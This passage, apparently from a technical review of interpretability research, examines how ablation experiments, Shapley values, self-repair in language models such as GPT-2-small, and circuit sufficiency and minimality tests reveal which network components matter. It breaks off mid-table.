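This matches the small example of the driver and the brake, and the two connections' Shapley values have the signs that example predicts. Physiologists call such a recovery the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s in which a second brain lesion restored behaviour that an earlier one had disrupted. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. The *Space Invaders* network shows that fixed connections and two competing outputs can produce the effect without healing or learning.

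Fakhar and Hilgetag also estimated the interaction for each of the 1,275 pairs of connections, averaged over different sets of other missing connections. The driver and the brake had by far the strongest "net-synergy", meaning that they contributed more together than separately. One of these connections merely prevents the damage that the other would do, so "synergy" here does not imply cooperation. The estimates for pairs are rougher than those for single connections because they rest on 100 random orders instead of 1,000. The researchers also chose the cut-off for a notable interaction arbitrarily.

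Their claim that the Shapley values corrected the bias of single removals seems too strong in general. The intact network can lose neuron 0 without harm, so the single removal correctly shows that this network does not depend on it. Neuron 0 ranks first only in an average over networks that have also lost many other parts. The driver and the brake directly explain the values of the two connections, but it is less clear why they should make the whole neuron rank first, since removing it takes away both.

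The Shapley values clearly helped by drawing attention to the connection from −4 to 0. Removing that connection alone had a negligible effect, so a researcher relying on single removals would have had no reason to look at it and could not have explained why the brake was so important.

The single removals that lowered the score most also changed the correlations between the neurons' activities most, while the Shapley values had no such relationship with the correlations. The researchers warn that this agreement may not confirm the single-removal ranking, because the score and the correlations both came from networks with one part missing. Any backup or brake that single removals fail to reveal could distort both measurements in the same way.

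The network's dependence on the brake also doesn't show what the game requires. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution could have deleted the connection from −4 but instead added a second connection to cancel it. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), they and several colleagues, including Konrad Kording of the microprocessor study, later extended the method to contributions that change over time.

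### From 51 connections to 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a much larger network that recognises photographs. They replaced each missing filter's output with the filter's mean output over a set of images, rather than with zero.

A network of this size has about 10⁵¹⁸² subsets of filters, so the researchers sampled random orders and removed filters one after another. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted all further changes as zero. They also stopped sampling filters that were already clearly inside or outside the top 100 and focused on the uncertain ones. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this selective sampling cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

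Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is a good control for the targeted removal, but it is weak evidence of redundancy because 20 is only about 0.1% of the filters.

The early stop affects what these values measure. If a network stops working after losing a modest share of its filters, removing a filter can change the accuracy only when it comes early in the order, so the recorded change is zero at most positions. The estimates therefore probably reflect nearly intact networks much more than the "all possible subsets" in the definition would suggest. That may be an advantage for anyone interested in the intact network, but a backup that takes over only after many losses will hardly show up in the estimates.

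Ghorbani and Zou did not retrain the network after each removal, because doing so for every subset would have taken far too much computation. Their results show that this version of Inception-v3 depends on a few filters, but with retraining, the other 17,000 might have learned to work without them.

### Interactions with a whole group

A researcher who already suspects that a particular group of parts has backups doesn't need to sample thousands of orders. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the group first and then test how much every other part matters in the damaged network. If S is the group and u is another part, the comparison is between

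Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S) and Δ({u}).

The effect of removing u is Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S) once S is gone, and Δ({u}) in the intact network. The difference, Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S) − Δ({u}), is the interaction between u and S, treating S as a single part. Removing an idle part has no effect in either case, but a backup becomes important once S is missing.

Gong and colleagues prove that this difference contains every interaction between u and the members of S, including those that involve three or more parts at once. They define the interaction of a set T as

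I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) Δ(A),

where A runs over all the subsets of T. For a pair this is the familiar formula. For three parts it adds the effect of removing all three and the three single effects, and subtracts the three pair effects.

The sign becomes harder to interpret with more than two parts. If any one of three parts is enough for the behaviour, only the triple removal does damage, and the interaction is 1 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the behaviour needs all three, every removal does full damage, and the interaction is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The two cases differ in their pair interactions, which are 0 in the first and −1 in the second.

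The researchers tested the method on GPT-2-small with sentences of the "Mary and John" type. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output and eight others that act as backups. Removing the three main heads reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 single removals, so this group is redundant by the same test as the OR network.

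Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could have found the eight backups if nobody had known about them. They removed the three main heads, then ranked the other 141 by how much more removing each one changed the model's predictions than it had before. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 67%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also removed 16 other groups of three heads that did similar damage to the model. Backups then ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time, so the method does not simply pick out heads that matter in any damaged model.

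The ranking still mixes some other heads in with the eight backups. Its average precision was 0.557, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 when all eight backups come first. The method also depends on the experimenter's choice of S and would miss a backup for some other group. In eight newer or differently built models, Gong and colleagues found that adding the highest-ranked parts to an incomplete circuit improved it more than adding the same number of random parts. Doing better than random parts is fairly easy, but for most of these models nobody has a list of the true backups to compare with.

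## When other parts make up for the loss

Gong and colleagues found that the three main name-copying heads of GPT-2-small directly add 2.52 points to the 2.57-point gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. Yet removing these heads hardly narrows the gap, because other heads then contribute more, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair happens within a single run and involves no training, so it bears on whether the current network depends on a part, not on whether the rest could learn to work without it.

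### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a part is what its own output adds to the final score while every other part keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is Δ, which also includes everything that changes when later parts recalculate their values. The difference between the two measures self-repair:

self-repair = direct effect − Δ.

Suppose a network's score for the right answer is c + r + k, where c is the output of the part to remove, r is the output of a later part that reads c, and k is everything else. On a certain input, c is 4. Two made-up networks differ in r and k:

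- in network 1, r = −0.75c and k = 2
- in network 2, r = max(0, 3 − c) and k = −1.

Both networks score 3 when intact, the first because 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 and the second because 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The direct effect of c is 4 in both. Setting c to zero raises r from −3 to 0 in network 1 and from 0 to 3 in network 2, leaving both with a score of 2. The total effect is therefore 1, and self-repair makes up for the other 3.

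In network 1, r cancels three quarters of c whenever c is present, while in network 2, r does nothing until c falls below 3. Removing only c raises r by 3 in both networks, but an experimenter can distinguish them using the other removals.

| Score after removing | Network 1 (counterweight) | Network 2 (reserve) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| r | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | −1 |
| Interaction I(c, r) | +3 | +3 |

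Both networks have the same interaction, although only network 2 has a backup. In network 1, removing r alone improves the score, and removing both r and c does no more damage than removing c alone. A positive interaction can therefore come from opposition between components as well as from redundancy.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and opposing neurons

In 2022, Kevin Wang and four colleagues described the first known case of a network compensating for removed parts, in GPT-2-small. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), when the group removed the main name-copying heads, "backup" heads contributed more and "negative" heads, which normally lower the correct name's score, had a weaker effect.

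The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured suggest that the backups account for only about half of the repair.

| Heads | Intact | Main heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole gap, including other parts | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The 133 other heads, which include the negative heads, together work against the right name in the intact model. Removing the main heads eliminates this effect, which helps the right name slightly more than the backup heads' extra contribution does.

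*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one negative head works. The head lowers the score of whatever word the model is already about to predict, so it has less to suppress once the main heads stop promoting the right name. By the paper's measure, two negative heads, which work differently from the backup heads, account for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, can compensate when another layer is ablated. They named this the Hydra effect. They, too, found parts late in the model that lower the score of the top-scoring word.

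Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked beyond single tasks. They replaced the output of each attention head in Pythia-1B with its output on other text, using one million tokens from the model's training data. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to avoid mistaking small random changes for repair. Many heads in the later layers showed imperfect self-repair, so removing them still made a small but noticeable difference to the scores.

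Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which enlarges the remaining values when a large one is removed, and part to a small number of late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Gong and colleagues later tested the role of normalisation in GPT-2-small by holding the rescaling factors at their intact values. The eight backups kept about 81% of the growth in their importance, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of it.

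### Removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed part, and its removal releases that opposition without switching anything on. To test this, they had to weaken a part gradually, because removing it completely cannot distinguish network 1 from network 2.

Researchers asked four language models whether short statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the model's answer. The researchers call these neurons the core.

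Let a be the core's value on a statement and a′ its value on the partner statement. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is d = a′ − a. At a dose of λ, the experimenter sets the core to

m − λd/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the core at a, a dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer favours either verdict, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. Rearranging the formula gives the dose of any replacement value v:

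λ(v) = 2(m − v)/d.

Suppose the core's value is 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner, and 4 on average over all statements. The usual replacements then change the core's value by very different amounts.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from another true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
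| Value from another false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing this core makes both statements look more false than a false statement normally does, so it adds a misleading signal instead of removing one. A resampled value either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on which statement supplies it. Replacing the value with the mean is neutral for this pair, but not for every pair. If another pair has values of 4.5 and 4.3, a replacement value of 4 is a dose of −4 on the true statement, because the pair's contrast is small. Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing the core with its mean produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction in their data.

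### Why the response should be a straight line

Consider a later unit that adds g times the core's value to some information b from elsewhere. Its value at dose λ is b + g(m − λd/2). To measure what it contributes to the verdict, the experimenter replaces this value with the one from the partner statement, where the core receives the mirror-image dose. That value is b′ + g(m + λd/2), and the difference between the two is

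(b − b′) − gdλ.

If each point of the unit's value adds w to the gap between the right and wrong verdicts, the unit's contribution is

E(λ) = w(b − b′) − wgdλ = own + γλ.

The constant term, own, is what the unit contributes from sources other than the core. The slope γ is the part of the core's signal that reaches the verdict through this unit. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight. In the intact model, where λ = 1, a counterweight contributes own + γ. Moving the core to the midpoint removes the negative γ and leaves own, so the contribution rises even though the unit follows the same rule as before.

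Replacing the core with any constant also has this result, as long as the constant is the same on both statements, because the core's value then no longer differs between them. In an appendix, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a constant can release a counterweight but cannot reverse the signal the counterweight receives. The dose of a constant still matters when reading a unit's value on a single prompt, because that value shifts in proportion to the dose.

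The derivation assumes that the unit responds in proportion to the core. Most real units don't do this exactly, and a reserve like the one in network 2 would stay flat at first and then rise. The response therefore has to be measured to see whether it is close to a straight line.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts downstream of the cores, mostly single neurons. They chose parts whose weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong". The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the parts, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the proportion may reflect how they chose the parts.

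In the intact Qwen model, the strongest counterweight pushed against the right verdict by 5.7 points. This effect shrank to zero as the dose fell, and at −7, the most extreme dose tested, the counterweight pushed toward the original verdict by 8.7 points.

They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. A curve with one extra term predicted the same doses about six times better by a squared-error measure, although the extra term hardly changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits most parts.

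The predictions also concerned averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a reserve switched on at a different point for each pair, its average could still rise smoothly. A smooth average therefore does not rule out thresholds on individual inputs.

The weights gave some independent support. Counterweights and relays whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But alignment does not predict a slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with a part's effect in the intact model as with the slope.

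Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on the name-copying task in GPT-2-small, for which other researchers had already chosen the parts and named their roles. They varied two main heads together over 300 pairs of sentences. Seven of the ten known heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. The head explained in *Copy Suppression* had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

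Two of the other three heads showed no measurable response. The third, another negative head, had a curved response because it receives most of the main heads' signal through the first negative head. When the researchers controlled the first negative head as well as the main heads, the curve became almost straight.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the increases they checked in three of the larger models. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a contribution often makes the numbers passed between layers smaller overall, while swapping in a partner's value need not. Ahmad and colleagues note that their check does not apply to deletion. Their results also don't rule out a part that is unconnected to the core in normal use and becomes active only after a removal. Apart from the GPT-2 test, all their results come from one true-or-false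 task, scored on a single word.

### Searching for parts that matter only after a loss

Gong and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which removing the main parts brings an idle backup into use. Their simplest example is a network with the output q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the main part is present and 0 once it is gone, and b is a backup with the value 1. While q is 1, b is multiplied by zero, so removing b or adjusting it slightly does not change the output. Tests of b alone in the intact network therefore cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant part, even though b supplies the whole output once q is 0.

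Their method, conditional co-ablation, ranks each candidate by how much more its removal changes the model's scores when the main group is missing than when it is present. The size of a change is its variance over all possible next word fragments, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives to them:

size = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where vᵢ is the change in the score of fragment i, pᵢ is its probability and v̄ is the weighted average change. An equal change in every score counts as nothing, because it leaves the predictions the same. The 141 candidate heads in GPT-2-small take 283 sets of runs besides the intact one, two for each head and one with only the main group missing.

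Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model raises the rate at which a known backup ranks above another head from 76% to 94%. Replacing heads with means or resampled values instead of zeros gave slightly better results, so the finding does not depend on using zeros.

In another comparison, Gong and colleagues found the backups almost as well without removing anything. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the three main heads, and a backup ranked higher 93% of the time. So the intact model contains strong clues to where the backups are, though methods that rate each head's importance separately miss them.

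To test whether the backup heads carry out the repair, the researchers removed the main heads and held the eight known backups at their values from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The gap between the names fell by a further 0.57 points. Holding the method's top eight heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Only four of that top eight were known backups, so either some unlisted heads also take part in the repair or the method picks up heads with other roles.

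Two further tests were less convincing. Removing the method's top eight heads along with the main heads should have the same effect as removing the known backups with them. The resulting gaps differed by an average of 0.99 points, compared with 1.24 for random heads, though Gong and colleagues describe the match as close. They also compared the ranking with how much repair each head carried out in 12 experiments on four groups of heads. The average rank correlation was only 0.12.

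### A reserve or a counterweight?

The data from Gong and colleagues fit a gradual response better than a switch. In one experiment, they weakened the three main heads in steps and measured how much further the gap fell when they also removed a backup.

| Share of main heads' output removed | Average effect of removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
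| 100% | 0.104 |

The backup components have a small effect even when nothing is missing, and each step increases that effect by almost the same amount. This is close to the linear relationship that Ahmad and colleagues propose, although these figures are also averages over many prompts.

Removing all eight backups from the intact model lowers the gap by 0.30 points, so unlike the counterweights in network 1, they help the right name even when the main heads are present. Removing them when the main heads are already gone lowers it by 1.02 points. If the backups only cancelled the main heads, they would have nothing left to cancel at that stage, and removing them would do no further damage.

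Both findings fit the formula own + γλ if own is large and positive and γ is negative. Such a head helps in the intact model and helps more when the main heads weaken. Ahmad and colleagues would still call it a counterweight, because their label depends only on the slope. Several of the counterweights in their Mistral model also support the right verdict when the model is intact. Their claim that apparent self-repair is "merely" the effect of a counterweight therefore seems too strong for the backup heads, though it suits the negative heads much better.

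Whether a head appears to be a backup can depend on how its response is measured. Gong and colleagues use head 6 of layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main heads are removed. The same head is one of the two in which Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response. Gong's group removed three heads and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad's group varied two heads and measured its total effect. The results are therefore compatible, but neither establishes what the head does.

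The two accounts of a small Δ have different consequences. If a counterweight is responsible, the small Δ is a fair measure of what the network loses, because the counterweight was already cancelling most of the part's large direct effect. The behaviour that survives comes from elsewhere, so searching for a backup would be a mistake, and removing the counterweight as well would do no harm. If a reserve is responsible, the behaviour depends on having either the part or its reserve, and losing both would be serious. In both cases, if most of the behaviour survives, the part is not necessary for it in this network as it stands.

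The table for the two made-up networks suggests that we can find out which it is by removing the later part twice, once from the intact network and once with the first part missing. Weakening the first part in small steps and measuring the effect on each input separately would also reveal any threshold that an average hides.

### Self-repair in smaller networks

The smallest trained model in either of the 2026 studies is GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, so neither study shows whether much smaller trained networks repair themselves. The mechanism doesn't require a large network, since the made-up networks need only one later part that reads from an earlier one.

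Redundancy alone does not demonstrate self-repair in a small network, which requires measuring what the other units contribute before and after the removal. The digit network could lose either unit of certain pairs and still recognise the same sixes, but the other units' contributions may not have changed, as in the OR network.

The *Space Invaders* network may partly compensate for losing a connection. Neuron 0 inhibits itself, so removing the connection that excites it should also reduce the inhibition. That would offset some of the loss and could explain why the score hardly changed. The published scores fit this explanation but don't measure the inhibition directly.

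In the hand-built ten-weight network, the contributions can be calculated exactly, and removing a whole unit produces no self-repair. B's final value is ReLU(x₀ − x₁) in the intact network and ReLU(−x₁ − ReLU(−x₀)) without A. These are equal when x₀ is negative, and the second is never larger when x₀ is positive, because B no longer receives the first number from A. B therefore never contributes more after A is removed, and by symmetry A never contributes more after B is removed.

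## Sets of parts that suffice on their own

The experiments so far removed a few parts of a network and recorded what broke. An experimenter can instead keep a few parts, remove all the others and record what still works. Researchers who want to explain one behaviour usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they propose as the mechanism. A circuit that works alone is weaker evidence for such a proposal than it looks, because one network can contain several such circuits, and the full network may not need any part of any of them.

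### Three tests for a circuit

Let N be the set of all parts of a network, K a proposed circuit, and N ∖ K everything outside it.

- K is sufficient if Δ(N ∖ K) is close to zero.
- K is necessary if Δ(K) is close to its maximum.
- K is minimal if it is sufficient and none of its proper subsets is.

A test for sufficiency usually replaces nearly the whole network at once, so the replacement value matters more than in a test for necessity, as the results in *Through the Looking Glass* showed.

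Suppose a signal can reach a network's output by two paths, one through part P₁ and then P₂, the other through Q₁ and then Q₂. The network outputs "yes" if the signal arrives by either path.

| Set | Sufficient | Necessary | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₂ | yes | no | yes |
| Q₁, Q₂ | yes | no | yes |
| P₁, Q₁ | no | yes | no |
| P₁, P₂, Q₁ | yes | yes | no |
| All four | yes | yes | no |

The circuit made up of P₁ and P₂ is sufficient, and it stops working if either part is removed. But the full network still works when P₁, P₂ or both are removed, because the signal takes the other path. No set of parts in this network passes all three tests.

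If adding parts never hurts, a part is necessary to the full network exactly when it belongs to every minimal set. Here the two minimal sets share no parts, so no part is necessary.

Minimality is easy to misjudge when adding parts can do harm. Suppose a network's output is z + c − d, where z is a useful signal between −2 and 2, and c and d are parts that always output 5. Removing only c makes the output always negative, and removing only d makes it always positive, so the output's sign no longer depends on z. Someone who removes one part at a time will therefore conclude that z, c and d are all necessary, even though z suffices on its own. Yavuz originally checked minimality one neuron at a time, then corrected the definition to cover every proper subset.

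### Every circuit in the ten-weight network

An experimenter could keep any of 1,024 sets of the hand-built network's ten weights. The following counts are calculated from those weights.

If a coin toss settles ties, only nine of the 1,024 sets keep the accuracy at 100%. All nine contain both input weights and all four recurrent weights, so these six weights are necessary. Each set also contains at least one output weight from each unit, but no single output weight is necessary. Four of the nine sets are minimal, with eight weights each, and each output weight appears in two of those four.

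These four circuits suggest different explanations of how the network answers. In one circuit, the active unit raises the score of the right answer, while in another it lowers the score of the wrong one. The intact network does both, so neither explanation is false, but each leaves out half of what happens at the output.

If ties go to "first", 30 sets keep the full score and the minimal sets shrink to five weights. Each of the two minimal sets contains both input weights, the weight from A to B, the weight from B to itself and one of B's output weights. As before, the scoring code supplies the answer "first". Under this rule, adding weights can also lower the score. Removing only A's weight to itself gives a score of 94.9%, although the nine remaining weights include a set of five that scores 100% alone.

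### Every explanation of a network for XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carried out this kind of search on small networks that had learned Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. The main example is XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the function perfectly.

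With two inputs and one output, a fully connected network of this shape has 18 connections, which can be kept or cut in 262,144 ways. A circuit, in the paper's definition, has to include at least one path from an input to an output. Its error on a set of inputs is

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which circuit and full network agree).

Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits with an error of exactly zero.

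They then tried to explain what the units in each circuit compute by treating them as logic gates such as AND and OR. An interpretation needs a rule for translating a unit's value into 0 or 1. It counts as consistent if running part of the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the gate. A single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

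Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR allows this because it can be computed in more than one way. For example, "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x" use different intermediate results. To test a match, an experimenter changes an intermediate result in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's units and compares the outputs. The researchers tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each matched perfectly in several places.

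XOR is a lenient test of a circuit because it has only four possible inputs. Four random yes-or-no answers would all be correct one time in 16, so some of the successful circuits may have matched XOR by chance. The network also had six hidden units for a task that two can do, which makes alternative circuits possible. But the test of the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, since it compares what happens inside the network as well as its answers, and it still didn't distinguish between them.

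### Twelve neurons in three language models

Yavuz looked for the same ambiguity in language models not built for the purpose. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz tried to change the answer by copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on a simpler question, whose answer was Simba, into the run on the full question. The answer counted as "flipped" if the model then scored Simba's name higher than Scar's.

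For each model and question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from among those whose copied values changed the scores most, and tested all 4,096 of their subsets.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest subset that flips, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest subset that flips, range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
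| Flipped by two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Copying the values of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

These subsets are sufficient in a narrower sense than a circuit. They can change an answer while the rest of the model runs as usual, but the experiment doesn't show that they could answer the question alone. Their effect is also not entirely specific to Simba, because copying values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the right answer's lead too, by a median of 85% to 92% in the three models.

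Two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice may be a mechanism and its backup, but simple addition can also produce them. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 point, whatever the others do. If the lead is 4.5 points, any five neurons flip the answer. That makes 792 minimal sets, and many pairs of them share no neurons. If the lead is 7.5 points, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Only the size of the lead differs between the two cases, and no neuron backs up another in either.

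Yavuz's data show the same dependence on the lead. Among answers that the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with a lead below 4 points had non-overlapping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen. The effects were also nearly additive, as only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the measurement threshold.

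Additive effects can't explain everything, however. If effects add, two separate subsets can each flip an answer only if all 12 neurons together move the scores by more than twice the lead. In Llama and Gemma, the median combined effect was less than twice the lead, yet most questions had two such subsets. Subsets also moved the scores about 20% less, on average, than the sum of their neurons' single effects, which suggests mild redundancy.

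The samples are small, with at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from scores without checking what the model then wrote. Yavuz did check the text for four subsets of four neurons in Qwen on the Lion King question. All four made the model write "Simba", and all contained the same two neurons. Each of these sets is minimal only within the 12 chosen neurons, so others may exist among the model's remaining neurons.

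### Models trained to have small circuits

One response to this ambiguity is to train networks whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

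The researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well enough. A node in these circuits is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the list of values passed between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

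Testing every set of nodes would be impossible, so they trained a switch for each one. Node i has a number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise its value stays fixed at its mean over the training text. With the model's own weights frozen, training adjusts the switches to reduce

task loss + k × (number of nodes switched on),

where k sets the price of a node. A switch jumps from off to on, which gives training no slope to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers then look for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final scores to recalibrate them.

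A set of parts is sufficient if it reaches the target loss on its own. At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another detects which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

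Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were necessary by removing them and leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance. The same experiment would have done no damage in the two-path network, so the result is good evidence that these models had no complete second path outside the circuit. A comparison with removing equally many random nodes would have made the evidence stronger.

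Redundancy can still exist inside a circuit. One model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. An attention layer writes this average to one position in the list of values, and the next attention layer writes almost the same pattern to the same position. The researchers simplified the circuit by hand, removing the later contribution and enlarging the earlier one to compensate. To check this, they replaced the later contribution in the full model with a scaled copy of the earlier one. This raised the loss on training text by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 nats when they set the later contribution to zero.

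The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It describes the algorithm well, but it is not strictly a subset of the trained network because the researchers rescaled two of its values. The second rescaling compensated for leaving out the final block of neurons. The unmodified trained network used that block and both attention layers.

The bracket circuit also passed a test that goes beyond sufficiency. If the model averages over the text, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model leave out the second bracket, and a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it add one too many. The full model made both errors. The circuit's right answers on the original task would not have been enough to predict them.

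Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing removed nodes at their means is a weaker test than replacing them with values from random text, which they found much harder to pass. They prefer using means to copying values from a paired example. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds text or a set, and both examples in each pair use the same variable name. Copying values between them would preserve the name, so an experimenter would miss the part of the circuit that carries it.

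The sparse models that contain these small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The results so far cover simple tasks in small models.

### Circuits that belong to no task in particular

A circuit can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for nearly everything, like the transistors whose loss stopped all three games. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic, the "Mary and John" sentences and science questions.

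The researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the answer on 1,000 examples of a task, using two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They listed the top 10% of parts for each example. The circuit for the task consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the parts, and once with single neurons.

Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and composition:

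necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

Their "specificity gap" is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average damage to it from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
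| Necessity, average | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

In circuits of heads and blocks, most of the same parts recur from one example to the next. But with circuits found by EAP-IG, removing one task's circuit damages a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. Removing a neuron circuit damages its own task much more than other tasks, but the circuit contains only a small fraction of the neurons that matter in any one example.

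Switching methods could also change the circuit more than switching tasks. Overlap here is the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

One result suggests that a task may sometimes have no single circuit. The researchers repeated the tests in Gemma-2-2B using features that a separate network had extracted from the model's values. Removing the 256 features common to most of the "Mary and John" examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The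 comparison is uneven, though, because each example's own list of features was at least four times as long as the common list.

Replacing values with means instead of zeros changed the main results little. The accuracy losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Average necessity changed by no more than 0.05 in any column of the table, although for RelP's neuron circuits it fell from 0.49 to 0.36 in one Llama model and from 0.48 to 0.39 in another. These experiments all removed a circuit and kept the rest, so the agreement doesn't extend to tests of sufficiency, which replace far more values.

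### How hard it is to find a minimal set

Finding one minimal set takes few tests if adding parts to a set that suffices never makes the behaviour fail. The experimenter removes each part in turn, in any order, and puts it back only if the behaviour fails without it. With n parts this takes n tests, so Yavuz's 12 neurons would need 12 tests, instead of the 4,096 needed to test every subset. But the order of removal determines which minimal set remains, and that set may not be the smallest one that suffices.

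Consider a network that must answer "yes" to four inputs and does so if at least one of its five units is active.

| Unit | Inputs that activate it |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 |
| Q | 3, 4 |
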